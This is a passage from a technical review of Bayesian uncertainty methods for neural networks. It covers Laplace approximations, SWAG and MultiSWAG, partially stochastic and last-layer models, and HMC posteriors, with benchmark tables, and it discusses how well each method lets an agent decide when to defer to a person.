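If h is much larger than λ, the peak is close to λ = 1/ŵ², where the prior variance equals the squared weight. MacKay describes the evidence as an automatic Occam's razor that penalises overly flexible models. Users can maximise the evidence without a validation set, either after training or at intervals during training.

The alternative is to choose λ by the likelihood of held-out data. Kristiadi and colleagues considered this inadequate because held-out examples resemble the training data and are therefore a poor test of whether the variance is right elsewhere, so they added the noise images. The evidence has the same weakness because it too depends only on the training data. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) also notes that the evidence is only approximate for deep networks.

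The uncertainty estimate also depends on how the weights are scaled across layers. Take a ReLU unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight a, both positive, so that an input of 1 gives an output of au. The settings u = 1, a = 1 and u = 10, a = 0.1 compute the same function, but the linearised variance from the prior alone is (u² + a²)/λ, which is 2/λ for the first and about 100/λ for the second. Weight decay favours the balanced version, though training may stop before reaching it. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) lists this dependence on parameterisation as a problem besides underfitting, and says it can make Laplace approximations unstable.

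### How well it works, and at what cost

Daxberger and colleagues argue in *Laplace Redux* that the method was unpopular because people wrongly thought it was computationally demanding, hard to implement and inaccurate. They released a software library for it and compared many variants. On trained networks, last-layer Laplace usually beat Laplace on all the weights because it underfitted less. They recommend last-layer Laplace by default, with a Kronecker-factored Gauss-Newton matrix, a prior precision chosen by maximizing the evidence, and the probit approximation for predictions.

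They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on three sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives averages over the three sets:

| | Confidence on unfamiliar images (%) | Unfamiliar images ranked as more uncertain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 76.1 | 92.1 |
| Laplace, default | 69.0 | 92.2 |
| Laplace, full last-layer covariance | 55.7 | 92.4 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 58.8 | 88.7 |
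| Deep ensemble of five | 65.4 | 94.0 |

The Laplace approximation made the network much less confident on unfamiliar images but hardly changed its ranking of images by confidence. An agent that refers a fixed share of its cases would therefore gain almost nothing from it here, while one that refers every case below a fixed confidence would refer many more of the unfamiliar images. The ensemble was the only method that clearly improved the ranking.

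The default needs little extra memory or computation. The network took up 11 megabytes on its own, 12 with Laplace, 22 with mean-field variational inference and 55 as an ensemble of five. Predictions take one pass, so they are about as fast as the plain network's. They are much slower if the agent has to sample from a Gaussian over all the layers. Kristiadi and colleagues needed 1.2 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test images with the plain network, 1.7 with last-layer Laplace and 151 with 20 samples from a Kronecker-factored Gaussian over all the layers.

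A Laplace approximation can also help an agent that learns several tasks in sequence. The Gaussian from one task becomes the prior for the next, which discourages large changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Daxberger and colleagues tested this on ten versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The Kronecker-factored version was still about 96 percent accurate after the tenth task, whereas a network trained the ordinary way lost its accuracy on the earlier ones.

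### Language-model adapters and other large networks

Large language models seem reasonably well calibrated after pre-training but often become overconfident when fine-tuned on a small dataset. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduces Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation after fine-tuning. It puts a Gaussian on the weights of the trained low-rank adapter in every layer. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and an adapter of rank 8, the Gaussian covers about 66,000 weights instead of 17 million.

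The remaining steps follow the linearised Laplace approximation. As Samplawski and colleagues describe it, the method computes a Kronecker-factored curvature matrix, adds the prior precision, and uses the Jacobian to turn the Gaussian over adapter weights into one over the logits. It then samples logits and averages the resulting probabilities. The language model needn't run again for each sample, although computing the Jacobian takes extra computation.

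The derivation assumes that the adapter's weights are at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, but they may not be once the prior is included. Immer and colleagues address the same problem in ordinary networks by continuing to train the linearised model, whose loss is convex and so has no poor local minima. This improved predictions on small datasets, but it requires storing the Jacobians for all the training data, which isn't practical for large models.

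*Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Faller and Martin, 2025) looks for a small set of directions that contains most of the uncertainty, and derives a subspace that is optimal in a certain sense for a given dataset. The reduced covariance closely matched the full one on networks small enough to check. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) instead studies which individual weights to treat as uncertain in the linearised model. *σTransfer* (2026) aims to carry uncertainty over from a small network to a large one, using a training scheme that adjusts the initialisation and the weight updates according to the network's width.

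Researchers are also trying to prevent underfitting without linearising. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) describes a method by Miani and colleagues (2025) that builds its distribution in the null space of the curvature matrix, where small changes to the weights don't change the predictions on the training data. In the two-weight example, the null space is the direction (1, 1). Draws restricted to it give a variance of 3.8 at (1, 1) and zero at (1, −1), so they can't worsen the fit to the data. They also leave out the uncertainty that remains at familiar inputs, which is small if the agent has seen many of them.

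### One Gaussian at one mode

The main objection to the Laplace approximation is that it describes the posterior only near one solution, while the posterior has many. Daxberger and colleagues accept this but say that a single mode may be less limiting in practice than it sounds. One reason is that small changes to the weights can change the function a lot on inputs unlike the training data. In regression experiments that Immer and colleagues cite, Foong and colleagues found in 2019 that linearised Laplace gave better uncertainty estimates in gaps between data than mean-field inference. So a single mode can capture at least some of the uncertainty that mean-field inference misses.

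Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021), in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, tested the objection more directly. They trained an ensemble on CIFAR-10 and fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to each member, which gives a mixture of Gaussians at several modes. They then measured how well each method separated familiar photographs from house numbers and from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes:

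| | Confidence on house numbers (%) | House numbers ranked as more uncertain (%) | CIFAR-100 ranked as more uncertain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 77.5 | 91.7 | 90.0 |
| One network with Laplace | 60.5 | 93.6 | 90.8 |
| Ensemble | 62.8 | 95.4 | 91.3 |
| Ensemble with Laplace | 52.3 | 96.2 | 92.0 |

A single Gaussian lowered confidence about as much as the whole ensemble. The ensemble improved the ranking more, and the single Gaussian's gain on house numbers is uncertain because the standard errors were above one percentage point. Adding Gaussians to the ensemble improved the ranking a little further, so the width within each mode and the differences between modes both carry some information.

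The objection is therefore stronger for a Thompson sampling agent than for one with a fixed confidence threshold. The agent with a threshold gets much of the benefit from one mode, but the Thompson sampling agent may not, because all its draws are variations on a single solution. If another solution fits the data equally well and predicts a high reward for an untried action, the agent will try that action only if the local Gaussian is wide enough to include the same prediction. A pessimistic agent could overlook a solution that predicts disaster in the same way. Both could use a mixture, but they would then have to train several networks, and the Laplace approximation takes little compute because it needs only one.

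## SWAG, and whether one region of weight space is enough

SWAG also puts a Gaussian around one trained network, but the Gaussian's width comes from the path the weights take during training, not from the curvature of the loss. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) builds SWAG (short for SWA-Gaussian) on an earlier method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA). Ordinary training gradually lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, so that the weights settle. SWA keeps the learning rate high and constant near the end of training and averages the weights from that period. Its inventors argue that ordinary training stops at the edge of a region of good solutions and that the average lies nearer the middle.

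### The algorithm

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a small random batch of examples. SWAG starts from a trained network and then works as follows:

1. Continue SGD at a constant learning rate.
2. At regular intervals, usually once per pass over the training data, take a snapshot of the weights. Use it to update a running average of the weights and another of their squares.
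3. Subtract the running average from the snapshot, and keep the last K of these deviations as the columns of a matrix D.
4. At the end, use the average weights θ̄ as the mean of the Gaussian. For each weight, the average square minus the square of the average gives a variance, and these variances form the diagonal matrix S.
5. Set the covariance to Σ = ½ (S + DDᵀ/(K − 1)).

The factor of ½ is there because S and the low-rank term DDᵀ/(K − 1) each include the variance of every weight. A draw from the Gaussian is

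θ = θ̄ + S^½ z₁ / √2 + D z₂ / √(2(K − 1))

where z₁ contains one standard normal number per weight and z₂ contains only K. The last term moves many weights together, in combinations that occurred during training.

On small photographs, Maddox and colleagues trained for 300 passes, took a snapshot of the weights after each of the last 140, set K to 20 and averaged the predictions of 30 draws. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales signals using averages computed from the training data. SWAG has to recompute those averages for every draw, and predictions were significantly worse without this step.

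### Why the path might resemble a posterior

Take one weight, and let h be the curvature of the loss averaged over N training examples. Each update pulls the weight towards the minimum, while the random choice of batch knocks it away again. The pull is weaker where the loss is flatter, so the weight wanders further, and a posterior is also wider where the loss is flatter. If the slope varies between examples with variance C, the batch size is B and the learning rate η is small, the variance of the weight settles at about

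ηC / (2Bh)

The Laplace approximation gives a posterior variance of 1/(Nh). The two variances agree if η = 2B/(NC). Mandt, Hoffman and Blei derived the same formula for many weights in 2017, with C averaged over the weights.

The derivation assumes that the gradient noise is Gaussian, doesn't depend on where the weights are, and is present in every direction. It also assumes small steps and a bowl-shaped loss. Even then, the snapshots have the right shape only if the noise is equally large in every direction. In theory, the noise is proportional to the curvature h when the model's predicted probabilities are correct. In that case h cancels out, and the snapshots vary as much in steep directions as in flat ones.

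Maddox and colleagues tested these assumptions on image classifiers and found that they fail. The total noise was roughly constant late in training, but the formula gave learning rates about ten times too large to use. One trained network had curvatures from −272 to 3,580, so its loss was not bowl-shaped. The fit was still better than these failures suggest, because SWAG's variance was largest in the directions where the loss rose most slowly. But they made this comparison only along directions the path had taken. They expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in a random direction, since the path covers very few of the available dimensions.

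The linear unit with two correlated weights shows how badly this can mislead an agent. All its training inputs have the form (1, −1), so each batch's errors raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount, while weight decay brings their sum to zero. The snapshots then never vary in the direction (1, 1). If each weight has variance s across the snapshots, the output variances are:

| Input | Exact posterior | SWAG |
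|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), never seen | 3.8 | s |
| (1, −1), seen often | 0.2 | 3s |

SWAG reverses the ranking, so an agent would refer the familiar input to a person before the unfamiliar one. Changing the learning rate would change s but not the order. This case is extreme because most directions in a real network receive at least a little noise. Still, Maddox and colleagues cite evidence that SGD moves mainly in the directions of highest curvature. They point out that averaging is useful there because predictions change fastest. The data also constrain these directions most, so an agent has the least to learn about them.

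### What the learning rate and the snapshots control

In the formula above, doubling the learning rate doubles the variance. Users normally choose the rate that gives the best likelihood on held-out data. As with the prior precision in a Laplace approximation, the resulting scale may be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, which matters most to a pessimistic agent.

The number of snapshots, K, limits the number of directions in which the weights can vary together. The length of the run also matters, because a weight takes roughly 1/(ηh) steps to reach its full spread, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a curvature of 0.001, that is 20,000 steps, or about 50 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 128. A shorter run would understate the variance, especially in the flattest directions. Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing K, since even a low-rank version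 was as accurate as the averaged network.

Maddox and colleagues reported good likelihoods for SWAG on CIFAR-100, using a network with 164 layers:

| | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.947 |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace, sampled | 0.788 |
| SWA (average weights only) | 0.737 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.692 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 0.677 |
| SWAG | 0.660 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.648 |
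| Three SWAG models combined | 0.618 |

One SWAG run performed nearly as well as an ensemble of five networks, with about a fifth of the training. But nearly three quarters of its gain over the plain network came from moving to the average weights, which involves no uncertainty. The gain was also small on a test closer to deference. The test used a network trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and measured the distance between the entropies of its predictions for familiar and unfamiliar classes. The distance was 3.31 for SWAG and 3.14 for the plain network.

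### Spread within a mode and across modes

All of SWAG's draws lie around one solution. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared how much predictions differ among such draws and among networks trained from different random starts. They sampled around a trained network by moving in random directions, by applying dropout, and by drawing from two Gaussians fitted to recent weights, one diagonal and one low-rank like SWAG's. They recorded each sample's accuracy and how often its predicted label differed from the original network's.

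Samples around one solution could differ more from the original only by becoming less accurate. Separately trained networks differed more at the same accuracy, and their advantage grew with harder datasets and stronger networks. Fort and colleagues also showed networks trained on CIFAR-10 some photographs of house numbers, and measured the disagreement among five samples from each method. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is proportional to mutual information:

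| Source of the five networks | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different points in one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

This is good evidence that a Gaussian around one solution leaves out a lot of disagreement about unfamiliar inputs. It may exaggerate the problem for SWAG, because Fort and colleagues fitted their Gaussians to ordinary training runs, in which the learning rate was falling. They also had no exact posterior to compare with, so their results don't show how much disagreement is right.

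The loss is high along a straight line between two modes, but earlier work had found curved paths between them where it stays low. Fort and colleagues confirmed this and found that the predictions change along the path even though the accuracy barely does. A sampler could in principle follow such a path from one mode to another, but SWAG's short run stays near its starting point. Fort and colleagues also tested a sampler that repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate to reach new modes, and found that its networks were more alike than separately trained ones.

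### MultiSWAG

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) proposed MultiSWAG, which uses both the spread within modes and the spread between them. It trains several networks from different starts, fits a SWAG Gaussian to each and averages predictions over 20 draws from every Gaussian. Wilson and Izmailov argue that the draws within each mode add to what the separate modes contribute.

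They tested MultiSWAG on CIFAR-10 photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. When both methods used the same small number of training runs, MultiSWAG had better likelihoods than a deep ensemble. On heavily blurred images, it was still clearly better when both used many runs. They also tried MultiSWA, which averages the predictions of the SWA solutions without sampling weights around them. It also beat the deep ensemble, so part of MultiSWAG's advantage comes from the SWA solutions being better than the ensemble's solutions.

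### When plain ensembles overtake

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, found that the advantage on familiar data disappears as the ensemble grows. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment (SST-2), and a set of molecules whose energy the network must predict (QM9). For each combination of dataset and network design they trained 30 networks, then fitted SWAG and last-layer Laplace approximations to each. They also tried a version of Laplace that reshapes the Gaussian to fit the posterior better. From these they built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20, with 30 random combinations for each size. On CIFAR-100, the negative log-likelihoods were:

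| Networks | Plain | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 1.002 | 0.960 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.863 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.813 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.772 | 0.779 |

SWAG is the best choice for one or two networks, but plain ensembles are slightly ahead with five or more. The differences are small, but the pattern was similar on the other datasets except QM9, where some Bayesian ensembles stayed slightly ahead. Averaged over all the datasets, the plain ensemble ranked last of five methods on likelihood with one network and first with 10 or 20.

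Jordahn and colleagues looked for a flaw in how they had combined the models. Shrinking the Gaussians, by multiplying their covariances by a factor below 1, improved the likelihood of the Bayesian ensemble in nearly every case they tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. More draws didn't help, since the results had levelled off by 200 draws. Giving better members more weight didn't help either, because the best weights were almost equal.

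A likely reason is that Jordahn and colleagues had tuned each Gaussian to make a single network well calibrated. Averaging such networks raises accuracy but usually lowers confidence, so the ensemble becomes underconfident. With SWAG on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 74.4 percent for one network to 79.4 percent for 20, while the calibration error rose from 0.020 to 0.079. Each Gaussian was wide enough to make up for the modes a single network misses, which is too wide once the ensemble includes other modes. An agent that asks for help whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold would then ask too often. Jordahn and colleagues suggest tuning the members together but did not try it. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against combining separately tuned posteriors than against modelling the spread within a mode.

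Jordahn and colleagues also tested the networks on unfamiliar data. They gave the image classifiers house numbers and the other CIFAR dataset, the sentiment classifiers financial news, and the molecule networks a different collection of molecules. Here, however, Bayesian ensembles remained better at ranking unfamiliar inputs as more uncertain, even with 10 or 20 members, though the margin was very small and their likelihoods on familiar data were worse. Which approximation ranked best depended on the dataset and the network. This fits Wilson and Izmailov's results, which most favoured MultiSWAG on badly corrupted images and with few networks. An agent that uses this ranking to decide when to defer might therefore gain a little from Gaussians around each ensemble member.

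### Cost compared with an ensemble of five

With the settings above, the costs are roughly as follows. One set of weights is a full copy of the network:

| | Sets of weights stored | Training runs | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| SWAG | 22 | 1 | 30 |
| MultiSWA, five runs | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MultiSWAG, five runs | 110 | 5 | 100 |

SWAG saves training but needs more storage and more computation for each prediction. It stores the mean, the average squares and 20 deviations, which make 22 sets of numbers, each as large as the network's set of weights. These can stay off the graphics processor until the agent needs a draw. Each new draw also requires fresh batch-normalisation averages, which Maddox and colleagues computed from a tenth of the training images on ImageNet. An agent can avoid recomputing these averages by saving 30 finished draws, but it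 then stores 30 networks.

The saving in training also depends on already having a good learning rate. For most of their networks, Jordahn and colleagues tried 21 rates with 100 further passes over the data each, or 2,100 passes to tune SWAG for one network. Training five of their smaller image classifiers takes at most 500 passes. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes diminishing returns from using more than five networks. On CIFAR-100, going from one plain network to five lowered the negative log-likelihood by 0.22, and going from five to 20 lowered it by only another 0.04.

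## Making only part of the network Bayesian

SWAG stores 22 numbers for every weight in the network, but most of that storage is unnecessary if only a few of the weights are random. A partially stochastic network has a distribution over some of its weights and ordinary trained values for the rest. Last-layer Laplace is one example. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) argue that making every weight random is no better in principle and brings no consistent benefit in practice. Partially stochastic networks are usually treated as a substitute for the full posterior that saves memory and computation.

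### How few random numbers a network needs

Sharma and colleagues prove that a wide enough network with fixed weights can approximate any continuous distribution of y given x as closely as one likes, using only as many Gaussian random biases as y has dimensions.

The proof combines two known results. One is that y can always be written as g(z, x), where z is Gaussian noise that doesn't depend on x and g is a fixed function. For example, if y is a waiting time that follows an exponential distribution with mean x, it can be written as y = −x ln(1 − u), where u is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z. The only source of randomness needed to produce the whole skewed distribution at every x is z. The other is that a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function, including g.

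The theorem requires g to be continuous and the noise to enter before the last layer, so that later layers can reshape it. It therefore doesn't cover regression networks with randomness only in the last layer. Their output is linear in the random weights, so Gaussian weights always give a Gaussian output. The theorem also doesn't cover fully random networks, because a layer of limited width with only random weights can lose information about x.

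A network can represent a predictive distribution without having the right epistemic uncertainty. In the waiting-time example, z represents only aleatoric uncertainty. An agent that mistook the spread over z for a lack of knowledge would keep referring the cases with the longest average waits, however much data it had. The proof also works with noise whose distribution is fixed in advance, so the noise need not depend on the data.

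The same ambiguity arises in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026). All the weights are fixed, and each unit picks at random between two activation functions, normally with equal probability. The paper uses the variance across passes as a single measure of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty combined.

### From the theorem to practice

Sharma and colleagues argue that Bayes' rule favours a distribution over every unknown weight only if inference is accurate, which it isn't in large networks even with extreme amounts of compute. They looked at three HMC chains that other researchers had run on 512 specialised chips. On some corrupted photographs, all three chains predicted the same label less than 60 percent of the time, while resampled versions of a single chain agreed more than 94 percent of the time. Each chain had therefore missed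 part of the posterior. This weakens the case for making every weight random, but it doesn't show that a partly random network gives better estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

Their experiments provide more direct evidence. On a regression problem with about 50 points, they trained a network normally and then ran HMC over only the first layer's weights. Compared with HMC over all the weights, training was about seven times faster, and the uncertainty still rose where there was a gap in the data. *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025) also uses ordinary training followed by HMC on chosen layers, with data on molecules and materials.

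Sharma and colleagues also trained mean-field variational networks on CIFAR-100:

| Random weights | Accuracy (%) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 0.862 |
| All | 77.7 | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 79.5 | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 78.9 | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 79.0 | 0.834 |

Making every weight random was worse than making none random, but so was making only the output layer random, which is the most common choice. Only one version clearly improved the likelihood. With a Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10, randomizing only the input and output layers worked slightly better than randomizing every layer, and used 900 times fewer random weights. With SWAG, randomizing only the input layer and first block worked better than randomizing the whole network, which needed 11 times the memory.

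Which layers were best to make Bayesian changed with the method, so a user can't know in advance which to choose. These image tests also measured likelihood and accuracy, which don't isolate epistemic uncertainty. On small regression datasets with artificial gaps, HMC's predictions in the gaps first improved and then got worse as more weights were made random.

### Bayesian linear regression on learned features

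The neural-linear model makes only the last layer random and does exact inference there. With φ(x) again standing for the features from the earlier layers, the outcome is

y = wᵀφ(x) + noise

where the noise has variance σ². Give each last-layer weight a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance α, and stack the training features into a matrix Φ with one row per example. The posterior over w is then Gaussian, with covariance V and mean m:

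V⁻¹ = I/α + ΦᵀΦ/σ²

m = VΦᵀY/σ²

where Y holds the training outcomes. The prediction for a new input has mean mᵀφ(x) and variance σ² + φ(x)ᵀVφ(x). The first term is noise and the second is epistemic.

Suppose there are two features, α and σ² are both 1, and all 99 training examples have features (1, 0). Then V⁻¹ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so V has 0.01 and 1:

| Input | Features | Epistemic variance |
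|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | (1, 0) | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar, with new features | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Unfamiliar, with familiar features | (1, 0) | 0.01 |

The variance has fallen to a hundredth of its prior value in the direction the data covered and hasn't changed in the other. The method's central weakness, shown in the last row, is that it treats the features as known. If the earlier layers map an unfamiliar input onto familiar features, the agent is as certain about that input as about the training data. If they map it to (0.1, 0), the variance is only 0.0001, and an agent that refers its most uncertain cases first would refer this input after every familiar one.

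So a lot depends on how the network learns its features. Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, point out that ordinary training does not encourage a network to learn features useful for estimating uncertainty away from the data. They compared several alternatives, including training the features to maximise the evidence. The table gives average test log-likelihoods on the naval propulsion data for networks with two hidden layers, where higher is better. In the gap version, the test examples come from a range of inputs missing from the training set.

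| | Ordinary test set | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.7 | −61 |
| Neural-linear, ordinary features | 6.7 | −42 |
| Neural-linear, features maximise the evidence | 8.6 | −12,295 |
| The same, with a tuned prior on the noise level | 8.0 | −2.3 |

The version that did worst in the gap did best on the ordinary test set. Its gap result also varied widely, with a standard error of about 7,500. It probably failed there because maximising the evidence over so many feature weights tends to overfit and push the estimated noise towards zero. A prior on the noise level prevented this failure.

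Ober and Rasmussen conclude that the neural-linear model is less likely than mean-field inference or dropout to fail in gaps in the training data, but that it needs careful tuning. They tuned most versions with 50 rounds of automated search. With sensible default settings, every two-layer version was significantly worse on at least one dataset. Tuning can therefore use up much of the compute that exact inference on one layer saves.

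### Variational Bayesian last layers

Training features on the evidence is also awkward because the evidence depends on the whole dataset at once, while large networks train on small batches. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, replace it with a lower bound that splits into a sum over examples. The last layer has a Gaussian q with mean m and covariance S, and for regression with N examples, training maximises the average over examples of

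log N(y | mᵀφ, σ²) − φᵀSφ/(2σ²)

minus KL(q ‖ p)/N, where p is the prior and N(y | mᵀφ, σ²) is the Gaussian density of the outcome y. The second term penalises variance in the directions that the training features use, and the KL term keeps the variance near the prior's in the other directions. In the example above, the best S has variances of exactly 0.01 and 1, the same as the closed form. For classification, the bound is looser.

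Training doesn't require random sampling. Users can train the last layer together with the features, add it to an already trained network, or combine it with Bayes by Backprop for the earlier layers. The extra computation grows with the square of the number of features, but is negligible compared with the rest of a large network. A classifier still samples its logits to make a prediction, but the software library *probly* (2026) draws all 100 samples after a single pass through the network.

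Harrison and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-100. The last two columns give the chance that an unfamiliar image ranks as more uncertain than a familiar one:

| | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | House numbers (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 80.4 | 0.107 | 79.9 | 79.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 80.2 | 0.031 | 80.0 | 79.7 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 80.4 | 0.210 | 83.4 | 81.1 |
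| Variational last layer | 80.7 | 0.040 | 84.9 | 79.1 |
| Variational last layer and features | 77.6 | 0.041 | 78.5 | 75.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.5 | 0.041 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

The variational last layer was the best of these at picking out house numbers, but no better than a plain network at picking out CIFAR-10 photographs, which look much more like the training data. This would be expected if similar photographs produce familiar features. However, its ranking used the highest class probability, which also reflects label noise, so this is weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty. Making the features random as well lowered accuracy and worsened both rankings, so a poor distribution over the features can evidently be worse than none.

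Results on language-model features are also mixed. Harrison and colleagues classified film reviews using features from a model with 175 billion weights. With few training examples, variational last layers had better likelihood and calibration than an ordinary classifier. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025), which proposes a rival method, notes that this test used only familiar data. In its own tests, the variational layers' confident predictions on familiar text were well calibrated, but the layers generally did poorly on shifted or unfamiliar text.

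### Choosing weights from the whole network

In subnetwork inference, the random weights can come from any layer. In *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2020) train a network normally, choose a small set of its weights, and fit a linearised Laplace approximation with a full covariance matrix to those weights alone.

The chosen set of weights should give a Gaussian as close as possible to the one over all the weights. The method measures closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the KL divergence, this distance stays finite when some weights have no variance. If the weights are independent, the squared distance is the sum of the variances of the weights left out, so the method keeps the weights with the highest variances. It assumes independence only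 for the selection, and the final Gaussian includes all the correlations among the chosen weights.

For an image network with 11.2 million weights, a full covariance matrix would take about 500 terabytes. Daxberger and colleagues kept 42,438 weights, or 0.38 percent, whose matrix takes about 7 gigabytes. A set of 1,000 weights needs 4 megabytes. Because fewer random weights would give less variance, they multiply each kept weight's prior variance by the ratio of total weights to kept weights. The method needs one backward pass per output to get the Jacobian, which is slow with many classes.

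On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the subnetwork had better likelihoods than an ensemble of five networks at every level of corruption, although the ensemble was more accurate. A subnetwork of randomly chosen weights did much worse. Sharma and colleagues later tested a subnetwork chosen by the same rule as the original, and it did worse than making the input and output layers stochastic.

The selection rule can miss uncertainty that an agent needs in order to notice unfamiliar inputs. When Daxberger and colleagues estimated the variances with a diagonal Laplace approximation, the rule picked weights attached to units that were off for every training image. They switched to SWAG's variances, which exclude such weights because their gradients are zero. Excluding them makes sense for familiar images, where they have no effect. But an unfamiliar image might switch one of those units on, and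 the agent would then have no uncertainty about that unit's contribution.

### Whether fixed features matter

A disease missing from the training scans may produce the same features as a healthy eye, because nothing in training required the network to tell them apart. *CLAPS* (2025) stress-tests last-layer Laplace on two kinds of unfamiliar input. When both the raw inputs and their features were unusual, the epistemic variance rose and the prediction intervals widened. When the raw inputs had changed a lot but their features still looked familiar, the errors grew while the variance rose only modestly. The test shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

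Comparisons on ordinary benchmarks are less clear. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) reports that variational networks with only a random last layer were about as good as fully random ones at detecting unfamiliar images after training on CIFAR-10, but worse on CINIC-10, a harder dataset. In the paper's fast single-pass version, restricting the randomness to the last layer made predictions up to 28 times faster. Training several last layers on shared features doesn't avoid the problem. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) warns that these layers tend to converge on the same function, which removes their disagreement.

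Two papers at the same 2026 conference reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) compared a model linearised in the last layer with one linearised in all the weights. In their theory, which covers randomly initialised networks whose width grows in proportion to the amount of data, the full version has an advantage only when there are many more examples than units per layer. In their experiments, that advantage disappeared after training. The last-layer version matched the full one across regression, image and language tasks with much less computation. They suggest that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves.

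Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* that last-layer methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they leave out the earlier layers. They want to correct this while keeping the low computational demands of last-layer methods. With 50,000 examples and 512 features, their formulas imply storing about 262,000 numbers for the last layer, compared with 2.5 billion for the fully linearised model. Their method estimates the earlier layers' contribution as a linear function of the last-layer features, which in effect gives the last layer a wider prior. They prove that the resulting variance is never below that of the standard last layer.

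Both papers could be right. If leaving out the earlier layers makes every variance too small by a similar factor, a deferring agent would lose little, while a pessimistic agent could be overconfident. Wilson and colleagues give good evidence that linearising the earlier layers adds little. This evidence gives less support to the idea that the features are certain, because both of their models describe small changes around one trained network, and another training run might have learned different features.

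The correction that Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues propose doesn't help when an unfamiliar input has last-layer features like those of the training data, because it depends only on those features. In the two-feature example, a prior with five times the variance would raise the variance at (0, 1) from 1 to 5 but leave it at about 0.01 at (1, 0). The unfamiliar input that maps to (1, 0) would still get the same variance as the training data.

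## What the exact posterior predicts, and what happens as networks grow

Dropout, variational inference, Laplace and SWAG all approximate a posterior that nobody can compute exactly. An approximation can mislead an agent because it is far from the posterior, or because the posterior itself is a poor guide, in which case a closer approximation makes matters worse. Distinguishing these faults requires samples from something near the exact posterior of a realistic network. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, obtained such samples by running HMC on 512 TPUs, chips designed for training neural networks.

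### HMC on modern networks

They sampled the weights of a 20-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and of a film-review classifier. To get a well-defined likelihood, they replaced batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one training image depend on the others in its batch. They also left out data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering the training images.

On CIFAR-10, each sample took about an hour and 70,248 small steps, each a pass over about 41,000 images. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The whole run used as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training, compared with 500 for one network and 25,000 for an ensemble of 50.

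They also tested Langevin sampling, which adds random noise to each SGD update so that the weights wander roughly as posterior samples would. A cyclical version adds momentum and repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. The distance in the table is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities, averaged over the test images:

| | Accuracy (%) | Same label as HMC (%) | Distance from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
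|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 |
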